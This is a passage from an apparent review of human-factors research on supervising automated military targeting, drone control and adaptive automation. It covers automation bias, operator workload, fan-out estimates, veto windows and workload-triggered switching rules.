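- An information aid listed possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with facts such as the distance between them, and left the choice to the participant.
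- A low-level decision aid listed all the pairings in order of priority.
- A medium-level decision aid showed the best three.
- A high-level decision aid showed only the best one.

The researchers also varied reliability, so that the decision aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time.

When the advice was right, every aid improved accuracy. Decision aids helped more than the information aid, and the one that recommended a single best choice helped most. Decision aids also significantly shortened the time to choose a target, which is a large part of their appeal to an army. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell drastically with all three decision aids but not with the information aid.

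Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo attribute the difference to who evaluates the options. An information aid leaves the raw data in view and does not pick a best option, so the user has to evaluate the options. A decision aid has already evaluated them, and its user may stop looking for alternatives.

This is good evidence that the stage makes a difference, though Parasuraman worked on the model, the experiment and the review, so more independent tests would help. It is weaker evidence for the recommendation to keep lethal decisions at a moderate level, because accuracy dropped even with the lowest decision aid, which only sorted the full list. If sorting a list is enough to cause the problem, a designer cannot avoid it by showing three options instead of one.

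Wrong advice also did more harm when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time. People check a mediocre aid because they keep catching its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which similarly found that people made more automation bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

A little algebra shows when a recommendation is worth having. Let *r* be the share of advice that is right, *g* the accuracy gained when it is right and *l* the accuracy lost when it is wrong, both compared with an information aid. The recommendation raises overall accuracy if *r* × *g* is greater than (1 − *r*) × *l*, or in other words if

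*r* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

Suppose good advice adds 10 percentage points and bad advice removes 40. The aid must then be right more than 80% of the time to help. If mistakes made on bad advice are also five times as serious, because they tend to involve hitting a civilian vehicle, the loss counts as 200 and the threshold rises to about 95%. The calculation treats the loss, *l*, as fixed, but the experiment suggests that it grows as the aid improves and its users relax. A designer who measures the loss with an early, error-prone version will probably set the threshold too low.

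Automated analysis can mislead people too. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) describes a 2008 experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which participants supervised a simulated system that involved several tasks at once, while an aid diagnosed its faults. The aid improved their performance overall, but about half of them followed a wrong diagnosis. A diagnosis is a conclusion about what is happening, so it belongs to the analysis stage of the four-stage model. High automation of the early stages is therefore safe only if operators can still see the evidence behind a conclusion and have time to examine it.

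### When the automation fails

Single experiments are small, and their results conflict. The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 of them, from fields including aviation and process control. Each compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher degree meant a higher level, a later stage or more stages. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment and correlated the rankings. A correlation of +1 means that the result always rises with the degree of automation, −1 that it always falls, and 0 that there is no consistent direction.

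| What the experiments measured | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and the person took over | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and somewhat lighter workload, but worse performance after a breakdown. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. They found no level of automation that gave the benefits without this drawback, which counts against the popular advice that a medium level is best.

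They then looked at the six experiments that compared support for analysis with support for choosing an action, including Crocoll and Coury's and Rovira's. The correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and that with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failure when automation moves from analysis to choosing actions. Someone who chooses every action has to keep up with the situation, and so is better prepared to take over.

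The explanation is plausible, but the evidence behind the −0.90 correlation is weaker than the figure suggests. Judging by the individual results, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. The correlations also show only whether results rose or fell together, so −0.90 does not mean that performance fell by 90%. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that predictions from models of this kind hold in complex real work.

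Breakdowns and wrong advice are also different failures. In the meta-analysis, a breakdown meant that the automation stopped and the person had to do the job by hand. Everyone notices when a targeting aid goes blank, but an aid that labels a bus a launcher keeps working normally. Rovira's experiment is a better guide to wrong advice, and the meta-analysis is a better guide to breakdowns.

The line between analysis and choice is also blurred in targeting. Crocoll and Coury's aid recommended an identity for an aircraft. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo count this as decision automation, although naming an object looks like analysis. Both views are reasonable, and a designer has to consider the rules of engagement as well as the software to place the boundary. If the rules allow attacks on any launcher in the valley, labeling a truck a "launcher" settles most of the decision. The label settles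 much less if the rules also require a check for civilians nearby.

A NASA presentation on the trade-off argues that transparency, meaning a display that shows how the automation works, supports situation awareness and so reduces the harm when automation fails. The meta-analysis did not find a benefit from better displays, but it had too few experiments to rule one out.

Giving each stage a different level of automation can itself confuse people. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2011 experiment by Calhoun and colleagues in which operators assigned sensor tasks to simulated drones and then planned the drones' routes. Operators did better when both tasks had the same level of automation, because they had less trouble remembering what the software was doing. The result does not apply directly here, since the two tasks are not stages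 of one decision, but it suggests that choosing the best level for each stage separately may not produce the best system.

### West Point cadets and AI advice

The newest test with future officers took place in May 2025, when Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to classify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, also aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same simple task in 2022.

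Each participant had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten aircraft, with part of the image hidden. In most trials the participant then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still being tested. They randomized whether the advice was right.

Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases and the public in 11.6%. (A summary table in the same paper gives higher rates, 14% and 23%, in roughly the same proportion.) Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to the cadets, but they switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). The researchers conclude that cadets have better calibrated trust in such systems, and suggest that military education may be part of the reason.

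A simpler explanation for some of the gap is that people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. In the practice round, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than chance. To separate the effects of training in the use of AI from those of skill at the task, an experiment would need two groups that recognise aircraft equally well.

The cadets' greater trust in a system described as well tested is also less reassuring than it seems, because in this experiment the description had no connection with accuracy and the advice was no better. Such trust is sensible in general, but an officer who hears that a targeting aid has passed its trials is in a similar position to the cadets if the trials took place in a desert and the trucks are now under trees.

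Too little trust can be as deadly as too much. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*. By their account, the Aegis system correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Their experiment gave every participant a recommended identity, so it cannot show whether cadets would have done better with evidence and no recommendation. Crocoll and Coury made that comparison in 1990, and it would be worth repeating with officers and a modern targeting aid.

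## Fixed levels tested on operators of several armed vehicles

The West Point cadets judged one aircraft at a time. Armed forces would like one person to look after several. The usual reasons, given by Crandall and Cummings (2008) in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, are lower running costs, greater human reach and more effective systems. At the time, however, a single Predator drone needed a crew of two.

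*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes drone control as three nested loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft in stable flight, the next navigates, and the outermost manages the mission and the payload, including any weapons. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too, so an operator who has to fly by hand has little attention left for targets. Designers therefore have to automate almost all of the flying and most of the navigation if they want one person to run four aircraft.

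The operator's workload then shifts to the outermost loop. Each extra aircraft brings more requests for approval under management by consent. Workload grows more slowly under management by exception, so part of the reduction in staff comes from removing approvals.

### Fan-out and waiting time

Researchers working on ground robots devised a simple estimate, called fan-out, of how many vehicles one person can handle. It uses neglect time, which is how long a vehicle can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to restore performance to that level.

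fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

With a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 20 seconds, fan-out is 60/20 + 1, or four aircraft. The operator spends 20 seconds on one aircraft, then has 60 seconds before it needs help again, enough to spend 20 seconds on each of three others. Designers like automation because it can increase fan-out. If better software extends neglect time to 180 seconds, the same operator can in theory handle ten aircraft.

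In this example, four aircraft keep the operator busy for all 80 seconds of every 80-second cycle. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) cite studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Even three aircraft would keep the operator busy 75% of the time.

Aircraft also don't take turns. Two may need help at once, in which case one has to wait, or an aircraft may need help without the operator noticing. Waiting can be costly in a strike. An aircraft may have only a narrow period in which to release a weapon, because friendly troops occupy the area before and after it. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the formula:

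fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The estimate falls from four vehicles to 2.5 if each aircraft waits an average of 20 seconds for the operator, and to two if it waits 40 seconds.

When they applied the formula to data from a simulator, the predicted capacity dropped by between 36% and 67%, depending on the operator's software. The drop was smallest with management by exception, which should have removed most of the queue. Aircraft whose problems the operator had not noticed, rather than aircraft in a queue, accounted for 63% of all waiting in a quiet session and 72% in a busy one, so faster controls would do little to reduce most of the waiting.

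Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit that applies only to identical vehicles working independently. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) later used the same idea in a dynamic model of workload. The basic formula is still useful because it shows that the number of vehicles per operator depends on how often the vehicles need help and how soon somebody notices.

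### Manual control, consent and exception

A 2002 experiment by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper was a major reason consent came to seem the sensible middle setting. Participants supervised one, two or four simulated aircraft searching for targets. They worked under manual control, consent or exception, and the experimenters also varied the accuracy of the software's advice.

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) report in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* that consent gave the best performance and situation awareness, although participants did not always rate the workload as lower. Performance under manual control fell sharply as the number of aircraft rose. Less reliable advice reduced trust, and this effect was larger with more aircraft. Trust was higher when people took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions.

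A 2004 follow-up by Ruff and other colleagues compared consent with exception, using two or four aircraft, and found no significant difference in performance or workload. This is probably because participants did not use exception as its designers intended. When the software announced an action, they consistently performed it themselves before the timer ran out, which made level 6 much like level 5 with a deadline. When the experimenters shortened the deadline, workload rose and performance got worse.

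Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite both experiments in support of consent. Going by the fuller account from Mitchell and colleagues, only the 2002 experiment does support it. The follow-up provides little evidence about what happens when operators let the timer run, because they rarely did.

Later work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory found another reason why a higher level of automation may not save time. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes an experiment in which people planned routes for one or three aircraft at three levels of automation. Participants took longer when automation was high, because the software was sometimes wrong and they spent time checking it. A commander would want them to check, but checking uses up the time the automation was meant to save.

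### Four strike aircraft and a 30-second veto

Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, the source of the waiting times, also tested the release of weapons. Each participant supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. The aircraft followed planned routes to their targets. The participant changed the plans when something unexpected happened, steered the aircraft around threats, and answered questions from a simulated commander.

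Twelve people took part. Nine were officer trainees or serving officers, and none had flown a military drone. After up to two hours of training, each did two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes and one with thirteen. Three people used each of four versions of the software:

| Version | Approximate level | Help from the software | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | A table of the schedule | The operator |
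| Passive | 2 | The schedule as a coloured timeline | The operator |
| Active | 4 | The timeline, with busy periods highlighted and advice to request later strike times | The operator |
| Super-active | 6 | The timeline | The software, unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds |

In the quieter session, all four versions gave similar scores. In the busier session, the exception version gave the best scores and the active version gave the worst, even though it offered more help than the two versions below it.

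The advice about strike times caused the trouble. Operators could ask to postpone a strike, and earlier requests were more likely to be approved. By the formula in the full report, a request made 15 minutes ahead had an 86% chance of approval, and one made a minute ahead had about a 12% chance. Participants did not know these figures, and those with the active version kept asking until the last moment. They also treated highlighted problems 10 or 15 minutes away as no less certain than those in the next five. While trying to perfect the schedule, they failed to notice aircraft that needed help.

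Cummings and Mitchell treat the active version as the closest to consent and contrast its poor result with Ruff's good one. The comparison is weak because the advice was about the timetable and the operator still fired by hand. No version prepared an attack and waited for approval. Mitchell and colleagues say they left out level 5 because it was similar to the levels they tested, but levels 5 and 6 are very different for a weapon. The experiment provides good evidence that a recommendation can distract people, but very little about consent to fire.

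Exception had a drawback that the scores did not fully reflect. During the sessions, the experimenters cancelled some targets and announced this with a red message and an audible alert. Participants still destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven of them in the busy session. These mistakes seemed more common with the manual and super-active versions, but there were too few to establish a difference. With the super-active version, the software would fire if the operator missed the message and did nothing.

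Cummings and Mitchell see this as a sign of automation bias. Although management by exception improved overall performance, they doubt that it is suitable where a mistaken weapon release would have severe consequences. They are more willing to use it for reconnaissance. Their advice is sensible, but the evidence for bias is weak. People using the manual version, who had to give the order themselves, also destroyed cancelled targets, so some of the mistakes may have come from missing a message while busy.

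Overloaded participants coped in different ways. One concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four but left one circling for nearly five minutes, flew another through a threat area and missed six targets. By then, neither participant was really supervising all four assigned aircraft.

### Retargeting missiles in flight

Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested operators who controlled more vehicles but had a narrower job. Their simulator represented the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that can receive a new target after launch. Earlier Tomahawks could not change course once fired. According to Cummings, one screen showed the missiles and targets on a terrain map, and the controller monitored the missiles and redirected them as the battle changed.

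Forty-two US Navy personnel handled 8, 12 or 16 missiles while also doing other tasks. They managed up to 12 effectively, but with 16, their situation awareness and three measures of performance were significantly worse. Cummings and Guerlain compare this with a similar decline among air traffic controllers handling 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

The controller was mostly deciding which missile should go to which target, because a missile in flight stays stable without help and never has to land. The result therefore doesn't show that one person can run 12 armed drones. The experiment also varied the number of missiles but not the level of automation, so it can't show whether management by consent or by exception works better.

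Porat and colleagues also found that operators could monitor more aircraft than they could control. Experienced military operators could supervise up to 15 aircraft with moderate automation when they only had to check that the aircraft were in working order. When they had to manage missions and payloads, the limit was three. The researchers then compared one operator with a team handling the same number of vehicles, and the team usually did better. One operator did better when the tasks were similar or the search areas overlapped, because nobody had to coordinate. For most missions, adding a second operator may work better than raising the level of automation.

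### Four hours with little to do

These experiments gave operators a lot to do in a short session, whereas real drone missions can involve hours of watching a house. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, cites a study in which 92% of Predator pilots reported moderate to total boredom. Hart's own experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested what happens when automation leaves the operator too little work.

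Each participant spent four hours supervising a small uncrewed boat and three uncrewed aircraft, one of them armed. The vehicles searched for targets and tracked them automatically. The operator identified each target, could add places to search, and had to approve every weapon launch. There were only four targets, and one became detectable each hour. Participants sat three to a room with magazines, snacks, phones and internet access, though each ran a separate mission. Hart tested 39 people and got usable data from 30.

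The mission required the operators to be busy for less than 2% of the time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. They were busy for 11%, because they made extra work by creating searches and revising plans. Video recordings showed them paying full attention 34% of the time, dividing their attention 22% of the time, and not attending to the mission for the other 44%. Full attention fell during the first three hours and then levelled off.

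Boredom did not harm everyone's performance. The best performer was fully attentive for 75% of the session. The runner-up joined a two-hour political argument but turned back to the screen about 42 times an hour. Five participants destroyed no hostile targets, and more than a third destroyed every one available.

Hart compared her results with those of an earlier, busier experiment and found both better and worse scores in the boring one. She concluded that low workload does not necessarily lower performance. The comparison slightly favors her participants, who had four hours to deal with two hostile targets, while those in the busy experiment had ten minutes to deal with five. The wide spread of scores is more informative than the average, because a commander cannot assume that the person on duty will be one of those who cope well.

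Participants who interacted more with the system found and destroyed targets more quickly, but tracking got worse because they interrupted software that did it well on its own. Giving a bored operator something to do therefore helps only if the task benefits from human involvement. Hart suggests that automation could help by adjusting the operator's workload during the mission.

Every launch in Hart's experiment needed approval, so distraction could only delay a strike. Distraction would be more dangerous under management by exception. If operators spend 44% of their time attending to something else, many warnings will begin while nobody is watching. A 30-second veto window will then be useful only if an alarm gets the operators' attention and they can work out what is happening in the time left.

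### Where consent works and where it fails

The case for consent as a middle setting rests mainly on its safer default and the 2002 experiment. Consent suits an operator with a few aircraft and a manageable rate of decisions. If each aircraft proposes an attack every two minutes and a careful check takes 20 seconds, four aircraft take up 67% of the operator's time, just under the 70% at which performance starts to suffer. Six take up all of it. With more than six, either the aircraft wait or the operator checks less carefully.

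A 2006 experiment by Dunlap and colleagues, summarised by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, shows the second outcome. Operators supervised four, six or eight combat drones whose software proposed plans, which they could accept, reject or replace with another. Because the proposals were usually correct, operators became used to accepting them, and at higher levels of automation they destroyed more objects that were not targets. The final design limited each operator to four drones. A record from such a system would show that a person had approved every attack, even those on objects that were not targets.

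Consent also fails when an attack has to happen faster than a person can examine it, as can happen in missile defence. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that Patriot crews had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement during the 2003 war in Iraq, when Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. They blame automation bias, but also report that the displays were confusing and often wrong and that crews lacked training. With the same displays and time limit, a crew might also have approved the shots if the system had required their consent.

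None of these simulator experiments reproduces the hardest part of a real attack. Hart's participants identified targets from symbols, so they never had to decide whether a blurred shape was a launcher or a bus. Nobody could die, and participants lost only points when a target was cancelled. Many participants were students. The strike experiment had three people per version, so one unusually good or careless person could change the result. The Navy missile experiment is stronger in this respect, though it didn't compare levels.

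The software is also old, and it planned routes and filled in timetables, whereas current systems such as Maven search real imagery for targets. Better software can lengthen neglect time and so raise the fan-out estimate. But operators may check more reliable software less, as Rovira's experiment suggested. If designers used the higher estimate to give each operator more vehicles, operators would also have less time to catch the software's remaining mistakes.

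## How automation can shift with the operator's workload

An operator may have nothing to do, then ten minutes later have two aircraft that need help at the same time. A fixed level of automation has to suit both situations. Adaptive automation is meant to adjust the level as the operator's needs change during the mission.

*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a US Army literature review (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes adaptive automation from two older arrangements, fixed and adaptable automation. Fixed automation keeps the division of work that its designer chose. For example, a pilot can turn an autopilot on or off, but the autopilot won't take on more work because the pilot is busy. Adaptable automation lets the operator change the level of automation, which gives an overloaded operator another task. In adaptive automation, the system starts the change,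 following a rule about the operator's state or the situation.

Adaptive automation must change the operator's share of the work. An autopilot that makes larger corrections in turbulence is not adaptive in this sense, because the pilot still has the same job. A system that detects overload and requests permission to take over a task is a borderline case, but engineers usually call it adaptive because the system detected the need for help.

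### From Rouse to the Cognitive Cockpit

The American engineer William Rouse proposed adaptive automation in 1976, and a year later described shifting tasks between pilot and computer according to the pilot's current workload. In *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, a 1992 report for the US Navy, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues quote Rouse's recollection of how pilots reacted to the idea. In 1974 and 1975, their comments ranged from thoughtful cautions to "outright ridicule". By 1987, they were fairly positive, though still conservative.

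In 1988 Peter Hancock and Mark Chignell proposed a more detailed theory, in which workload depends on how far operators feel they are from a goal, how much time is left and how much effort the goal will take. Operators already manage their workload by planning ahead and postponing tasks. An adaptive system would compare the demand with the operator's spare capacity, then move subtasks to the computer or simplify the task.

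By then Lockheed was working on the Pilot's Associate, a computer assistant for American combat pilots that used a model of the pilot to decide when to help. Its developers thought the pilot should consent to changes in the level of automation, except when inaction would have immediate and dire consequences. The US Army's later Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, for helicopters, had passed simulator and flight tests by 1999. Britain's Cognitive Cockpit, the project behind PACT, added a monitor of the pilot's physical and mental state. Other software assessed the tactical situation, and a task manager used both assessments to decide what to automate within limits the pilot had set.

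### The cycle of a shift

Most designs go through the same six steps:

1. *Sense.* The system records something about the operator, such as pupil size or missed alerts, or about the situation, such as how many aircraft need attention.
2. *Estimate.* Software turns the recordings into a workload estimate. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* points out that workload rises when demands grow or when capacity falls, so four aircraft may overload a tired operator and not a fresh one.
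3. *Compare.* The software checks the estimate against a threshold.
4. *Change.* If the estimate is past the threshold, the system takes over a task or raises its level of automation.
5. *Tell.* The display shows the operator what has changed.
6. *Hand back.* When workload has fallen, the operator gets the task back.

A simulator at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory runs the whole cycle, but it estimates workload from the pilot's tasks instead of sensing it. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, November 2025) describes sessions in which pilots handled four tasks at once: tracking, radio messages, fuel management and watching warning lights. The researchers had calculated a workload score for each of the 192 combinations of subtasks. The software used these scores to estimate workload over the past 10 seconds and project it 5 seconds ahead.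 When workload was above a red line, the software selected the task whose removal from the pilot was expected to help most. When workload was below a green line, it selected a task to give back. In some sessions the software made the change itself, and in others it only coloured a switch to suggest the change.

The researchers used calculated scores because they considered it not yet feasible to turn raw, noisy physiological signals into usable commands. Sensing the operator's workload is still the weak part of these systems fifty years after Rouse's proposal.

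Handing a task back to the operator is harder than it looks because, as Bainbridge pointed out, the operator needs a current picture of the situation to take over. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, found that workload stays raised for a while after a task passes between operator and automation, so every shift burdens the operator, including the shifts meant to help.

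### What can trigger a shift

Mission events are the simplest trigger. The automation comes on when an event listed in advance occurs. The Aegis system works partly this way, according to Parasuraman and colleagues. The ship's commander sets rules, called doctrine, which are deliberately few and simple so that the commander can foresee their effects. In one mode, the system prepares a missile when an enemy aircraft reaches a specified range, and the operator presses the fire button. In the fully automatic mode, the ship's defences fire without the operator.

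The main advantage of event triggers is that people set the rules before combat, when they have time to think. The triggers typically fail because they don't account for how well the operator is coping. Automation takes over work when a listed event occurs, even if the operator is managing well, and doesn't take over when an unlisted event overwhelms the operator.

Triggering automation by measured performance tailors it more closely to the individual operator. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* describes a simulator in which target-recognition software came on only if the operator was noticing fewer than half of the changes on a map. This kind of trigger tends to act too late, because performance measures can take from tens of seconds to many minutes, and by then the operator is already doing badly. Someone supervising a quiet system also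 presses few buttons, which leaves little to measure, and an extra test task would add to the workload.

*Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* describes an air traffic control system that offers advice once the controller has made too many "self-complicating" decisions. This timing is meant to provide help before workload becomes high.

A model of the operator can predict workload from upcoming tasks. A 1978 model treats the pilot as handling a queue of tasks one at a time. Aircraft subsystems that need attention join the queue, and a large flying error goes to the front. Such a model needs no sensors on the pilot, and engineers can test it before anyone flies. But it tends to describe an average pilot, so the automation helps a skilled pilot too soon and a tired one too late. Its predictions are also less reliable in combat, because the enemy tries to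 do the unexpected.

Physiological signals can be measured continuously, even when the operator is only watching. Rowan reviews evidence that as workload rises, pupils widen, people blink less, and the time between heartbeats becomes shorter and less variable. The typical error is to mistake something else for workload, because pupils also react to light, and movement disturbs optical brain sensors. These signals also differ enough between people that each operator needs a personal baseline. Even a correct reading may not show which task to automate. A pilot with too much to look at may still cope with spoken information, so automating the radio would achieve little.

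Hybrid triggers combine several signals. Park, Trafton and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive automation and cue invocation*, tested one that used critical events together with eye movements, which indicate where the operator's attention is. One signal can correct another, but the designer has to decide what happens when they disagree. A system that shifts only when every signal indicates overload will miss real overloads, while one that shifts on any single signal will make more unnecessary shifts.

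### A rule with two thresholds

A single threshold works badly whatever the trigger. An estimate that hovers around it will switch the automation on and off repeatedly, and each switch interrupts the operator. The usual remedy is to use a higher threshold for switching on than for switching off, and to require the estimate to stay past the threshold for some time. With *W* as estimated workload, *U* as the upper threshold and *L* as the lower one:

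- if *W* ≥ *U* for a set time, raise the level of automation;
- if *W* ≤ *L* for a set time, lower it;
- otherwise, leave it alone.

The trace below is invented for illustration. Workload is estimated every 10 seconds on a scale from 0 to 100. The single-threshold system automates a task whenever the estimate is 70 or more. The other system has an upper threshold of 70 and a lower one of 50, and needs two readings in a row before it switches.

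| Seconds | Estimated workload | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | Manual | Manual |
| 10 | 72 | Automated | Manual |
| 20 | 68 | Manual | Manual |
| 30 | 73 | Automated | Manual |
| 40 | 76 | Automated | Automated |
| 50 | 67 | Manual | Automated |
| 60 | 71 | Automated | Automated |
| 70 | 58 | Manual | Automated |
| 80 | 49 | Manual | Automated |
| 90 | 52 | Manual | Automated |
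| 100 | 48 | Manual | Automated |
| 110 | 45 | Manual | Manual |

The first system switches six times in under two minutes and the second switches twice. However, the second system starts helping the operator at 40 seconds instead of 10 and does not return the task until 110 seconds. A 30-second delay may not matter in route planning, but it is longer than the 15 seconds Patriot crews had to veto an engagement.

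The trace also doesn't show that automation lowers the workload that triggered it. Suppose the system takes over the sensors and the operator's estimated workload drops 15 points, from 72 to 57. If the lower threshold is 60, the system hands the sensors back, workload returns to 72, and the cycle starts again. The gap between the thresholds therefore has to be larger than the drop in workload that automation produces.

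*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) sets out a full rule of this type for CODA, an assistant that can take over routine jobs from air traffic controllers. Each step up or down has its own threshold and minimum wait, and the wait before stepping down is at least as long as the wait before stepping up. As a sensible safeguard against poor sensing, CODA cannot enter its most active mode if its estimate of the controller's mental state is missing or too uncertain.

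### Why half the shifts may be unnecessary

A system that switches stably can still misjudge the operator's workload. Suppose an operator is overloaded 10% of the time, and a detector is right 90% of the time whether or not the operator is overloaded. In 1,000 checks, the operator is overloaded in 100, and the detector catches 90 of these. In the other 900, it raises 90 false alarms. If every alarm triggers a shift, half of the 180 shifts happen when the operator is not overloaded.

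More generally, if *p* is the share of time with overload, *s* the share of overloads detected and *f* the false-alarm rate, the proportion of shifts that are justified is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

False alarms matter so much because operators spend far more time under ordinary workload than overloaded. If they are overloaded only 5% of the time, fewer than a third of the automation changes triggered by the same detector will occur during actual overload.

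Waiting for two alarms in a row should reduce unjustified shifts. If the errors were independent, 90% of shifts would be justified, although the system would miss 19% of overloads instead of 10%. But errors often persist from one reading to the next. A pilot who turns toward the sun will have small pupils for several readings, and a detector that depends on pupil size will be wrong in all of them.

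A hybrid trigger can do better by using the detector only in certain situations. If operators are overloaded half the time during missile attacks, and the system uses the detector only during those attacks, 90% of its shifts will be justified, even though the detector is no more accurate. However, the system won't respond to overload at other times.

### Learning when to shift

Recent work tries to derive thresholds more systematically. CODA rates traffic, task load and the controller's need for support as low, medium or high, both now and in the near future. The resulting 3⁶, or 729, possible combinations are too many for anyone to review. Veyrié and colleagues therefore train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to sort them into a few groups, each assigned more automation, less automation or no change. The tree is at most four questions deep, so a safety analyst can read every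 rule.

For its live switching rule, CODA converts the ratings to 1, 2 and 3 and takes a weighted average of the present and predicted values. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, medium traffic now and high traffic soon would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. CODA then bases the switching decision on the highest of the three scores, which makes the assistant quick to help but means that one mistaken score can trigger a shift.

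In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) use a learning program that feeds inputs to a psychological model of a driver, records the responses, and builds a much simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way. A second program treats driving as a game between the automation and this simplified driver. It searches for a strategy, including when to step in, that avoids every unsafe state whatever the simplified driver does. If no such strategy exists, the designer has to give the automation more powers or learn a better model of the driver.

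This is an attractive way to find out during design that a planned level of automation cannot work. However, the guarantee covers only behaviour that the simplified driver model can produce, and the researchers had not yet applied their procedure for correcting that model to the driving example. Real operators will do things the model does not include, particularly under fire.

### What the system can shift

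Adaptive systems can reduce an operator's workload without automating any decision. Kohn, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *An Approach and Three-Dimension Taxonomy for Adaptive User Interfaces*, list such measures for an interface that controls a swarm of drones. The interface can hold back low-priority alerts, group similar ones together, or shrink everything except the most urgent task. It can also raise the level of automation by highlighting or preselecting a recommended answer.

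In one example, an overloaded operator has to identify a possible enemy. The interface postpones battery alerts and map updates, and displays or preselects the target type that the recognition software recommends. Postponing the battery alerts seems clearly right. Preselecting the target type is more doubtful, because the operator receives the strongest suggestion when they have the least time to check it.

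The same detector error therefore has very different consequences, depending on what the system shifts:

| Task | Shift without overload | Overload missed |
|---|---|---|
| Route planning | An unwanted route, which the operator can usually correct | Late changes of route |
| Sensor handling | The camera may leave something the operator was watching, and that view is lost | Parts of the area go unwatched |
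| Target cueing | An operator with time to search starts from the software's suggestions instead | A hurried search |
| Weapon release | A strike may go ahead without approval | A strike comes late or not at all |

Veyrié and colleagues limit CODA to tasks that the controller can see, interrupt and reverse, and that do not affect the safe distance between aircraft. The limits depend on a task's purpose, so CODA may help with a speed change that smooths traffic but not with one that keeps two aircraft apart. Similar limits for an armed drone would treat a new route home differently from a new route into firing position. They would also exclude weapon release, because it cannot be reversed.

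If overload switches a drone from management by consent to firing unless the operator vetoes it within 20 seconds, the operator gets a veto when they are too busy to use it. A better overload detector would not solve this problem, though it would reduce the false detections that remove the protection of consent for no reason. A designer could instead automate the routes and postpone minor alerts, which would leave the operator more time to decide whether to fire.

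In missile defence, even an alert crew may have too little time to respond. In that case, an incoming missile is a better trigger for changing the level of automation than the operator's heart rate.

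## What experiments with workload-adaptive automation found

Software that takes over part of an operator's work when it detects signs of overload may improve results simply because the operator has less to do, so an improvement does not show that the timing of the help mattered. Testing the effect of timing requires comparing adaptive help with the same help given on a fixed schedule. Few experiments make this comparison.

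### Missed changes on a map

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) made this comparison in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*. Participants supervised one simulated drone and one ground vehicle on five-minute reconnaissance missions. The drone detected possible targets, and the participant had six seconds to zoom in on each one and label it before it disappeared. The ground vehicle stopped seven times and waited for an instruction to continue or take another route. Participants also had to answer radio messages, including questions about where enemy troops were, and press a key when they noticed that an icon on a map had moved, which happened occasionally.

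The first experiment, which had no automation, was used to set the difficulty of the tasks and to check whether missed changes of position on the map were a usable sign that people were losing track of the situation. Sixteen young adults noticed only 13% of the changes that coincided with a flashing alert from the ground vehicle. They noticed 35% of the changes that happened while they were working with the drone, averaged across 42% with fewer drone targets and 28% with twice as many.

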